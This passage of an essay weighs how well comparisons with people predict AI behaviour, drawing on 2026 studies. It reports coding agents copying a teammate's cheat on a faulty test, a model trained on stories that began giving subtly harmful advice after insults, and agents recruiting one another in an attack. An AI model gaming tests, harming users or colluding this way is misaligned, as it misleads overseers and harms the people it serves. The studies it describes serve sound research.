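Comparing the agents with people predicted several of the results well. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record labelled it accepted, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In an experiment without labels, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record already labelled the cheat accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

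The tool comparison failed to predict the agents' behavior, because they broke an explicit rule. The alien comparison did somewhat better, but 93% of the agents working alone did not satisfy the faulty test, even though they could read it and had the means to satisfy it. An agent that cared only about its score should not have needed a teammate's example to do so.

Some results seem to fit a social explanation less well. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat made no difference. Most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid's second explanation is that the record shows agents a method. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat might be the first working solution an agent had seen,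 and language models readily adopt solutions that appear in their input. Both explanations may be partly right.

The comparison with a person also worked less well once memory mattered. Among agents who moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A programmer who picks up a bad habit carries it from one job to the next, but most of this habit did not carry over to the fresh agent. Judging whether "the agent" has been corrupted therefore requires knowing what text the next copy will read.

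Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. People differ in honesty too, but picturing both models as people doesn't help predict which one will cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may be part of the reason the models differ.

No humans attempted the task, so nobody knows whether their rate would be close to 94%. Programmers who saw one colleague get away with cheating might copy it far less often. The experiments support using people to predict the direction in which approval and warnings will change an agent's behavior, but not the size of the change.

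### Tasks that people find easy

AI systems often fail at tasks easier than ones they can do, so they don't fit people's usual assumption that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, especially misjudging positions and miscounting objects.

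Models also tended to be more accurate in the categories where people were less accurate. On an earlier, larger set of questions, people were least accurate in mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate in vision (84%). On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, the models averaged 98% in mathematics and 83% in vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

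The researchers included only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong, which may have exaggerated this reversal. An ordinary photograph might be enough to make a model miscount, but a logic question may need to be tricky enough to confuse people as well before a model gets it wrong. The percentages also don't show that people are better overall. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original versions of the questions in the final set, which is lower than the best models' scores on the whole set.

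When Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on reasoning, the share of question groups it always got right rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. A person who takes longer over a picture can look again, but a model that produces more reasoning apparently doesn't see much better. This difference matters for anyone who judges an AI system by analogy with people.

Nor did success on one question say much about the next. Each group contained four versions of a question that required the same skill. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given version correctly four times in a row. If failures on the four versions were unrelated, its chance of doing this for a whole group would be

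0.938⁴ ≈ 77%

The actual figure was 80.5%, so failing one version was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others. We would normally expect someone who can count the mugs in one photograph to be able to count them in a similar one. But the researchers tested people on only one version of each question, so the results don't show how consistent people would have been.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found uneven visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, but another model perceived colour better. The best score for recognising text content was only 45.3%.

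Comparing the models to calculators would have worked better here than comparing them to people, since calculators are good at arithmetic and can't see. But a calculator gives the same answer every time, and these models often did not. Some of their mistakes were also rather human. They sometimes gave the standard answer to a version of a famous riddle with a crucial detail changed, and three of the four people asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

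In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), participants predicted whether Vicki, an AI trained to answer questions about images, would get particular questions right. They expected it to do well at counting, which such systems were bad at. This mistake may have come from comparing Vicki to a person, who can count, or to a computer, which is supposed to be good with numbers.

### Authors who turn into their characters

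None of the comparisons in the table predicted the main result of *Story Imprinting* (2026). The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 stories about people helping one another. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. Without this training, the rate after an insult was 0.3%.

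When a model was trained to write stories on request, the assistant took on the conduct of the characters. The school-play comparison would suggest that the model learns only to write stories, just as a novelist who writes about a poisoner does not usually become one. The assistant copied characters more when they resembled it, adopting the habits of helpful characters more often than those of dismissive ones. It also copied characters from universities such as Yale and Cambridge more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities.

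The researchers think this may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained no AI characters. A defender could reply that the stories changed the trained model's predictions about how helpful characters behave, including the assistant. Marks and colleagues already recommend adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data for a similar reason. But if the account can explain both a model that adopts a character's traits and one that doesn't, it needs a rule that predicts which will happen. That rule may depend partly on how closely the character resembles the assistant, which researchers can test with new stories.

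### Five assumptions in AI research

Comparisons with people also affect which methods researchers try. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, presented at a language technology conference in July 2026, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng identify five anthropomorphic assumptions and describe alternatives to each.

| Assumption | Alternative | Evidence for the alternative |
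|---|---|---|
| Human-like methods are best for training | Feed models raw bytes instead of pieces of words; let them reason in internal numbers instead of sentences | Bytes show promise for handling misspellings and different languages |
| A safe model should reason about human values | Write detailed rules for each role; keep outputs within set limits, as engineers do with other systems | Mostly proposals, though training without instructions has matched the usual method on various tasks |
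| Tests of human ability also measure models | Design tests around how models learn | Such tests have revealed failures that human tests can miss |
| Human-like behaviour deserves human-like judgements or implies intentions | Treat it as role-play and examine the training | A different interpretation more than an experimental result |
| Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Use structured prompts and interfaces | The most effective prompts are often structured and sometimes unintuitive |

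The evidence that these alternatives work better is uneven, and Ibrahim and Cheng do not want researchers to abandon comparisons with people. They credit such comparisons with important advances, including prompts that ask a model to think step by step. But they also cite a study in which examples of random text improved performance as much as examples of worked reasoning did, so a method inspired by people can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how people think.

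A better engineering method doesn't necessarily lead to better predictions of what models do. Even if models trained on bytes outperform the rest, a comparison with people might still predict when they will flatter a user. The third assumption bears most directly on prediction. One team Ibrahim and Cheng cite asked what weaknesses would result from training models to predict likely text. The team found failures related to how probable the task or example was, even in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The same approach could have predicted the mistakes with altered riddles, because the familiar version is much more common in the training text. This approach requires some knowledge of how the system was made, but no comparison with a person, a tool or an alien.

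### Which questions suit the comparison

On present evidence, comparisons with people are most useful for predicting how language models respond to meaning and social context. This includes what models will infer from an instruction, whether approval will encourage them to break a rule, and what character a piece of training might bring out. Models learned these patterns from human writing. The comparison is less reliable for predicting how strong an effect will be, so anyone who needs a rate has to measure it on the specific model.

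Comparing AI systems with people is a poor guide to what the systems can do. A system's success at a hard task is weak evidence that it will succeed at an easy one, and one correct answer is weak evidence that it is reliable. The comparison also misleads people about memory and identity, because an agent can lose a habit when its conversation ends, or pass it to many other agents at once through a shared file. Nor can the comparison establish a system's motives, because a model that learns from human text can play a kind person or a cruel one. Whether a system lacks concern for others, as Herd supposes, or becomes more moral as it becomes more intelligent, as many people expect, depends on its training.

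Even the useful predictions may not hold for future systems. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about superintelligent AI, accepts that the learned-character account has had successes but calls it an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. In the discussion below it, the author argues that developers increasingly reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, and that the best solutions will eventually be cleverer than anything a person has written. Rewarding those solutions, the author argues, would strengthen new machinery in the model at the expense of the parts that simulate people. A critic replied that this machinery would mostly improve reasoning, while the model's motives would still come from the characters it had learned.

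A system can pursue a goal without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues mention programs that became superhuman at chess and Go without learning from human games. They had not noticed the human comparison becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training, but they had not measured this. The attack on Hugging Face the following summer suggests why the comparison's usefulness needs measuring, since the agents recruited one another much as people might, but for a goal that few people would share.
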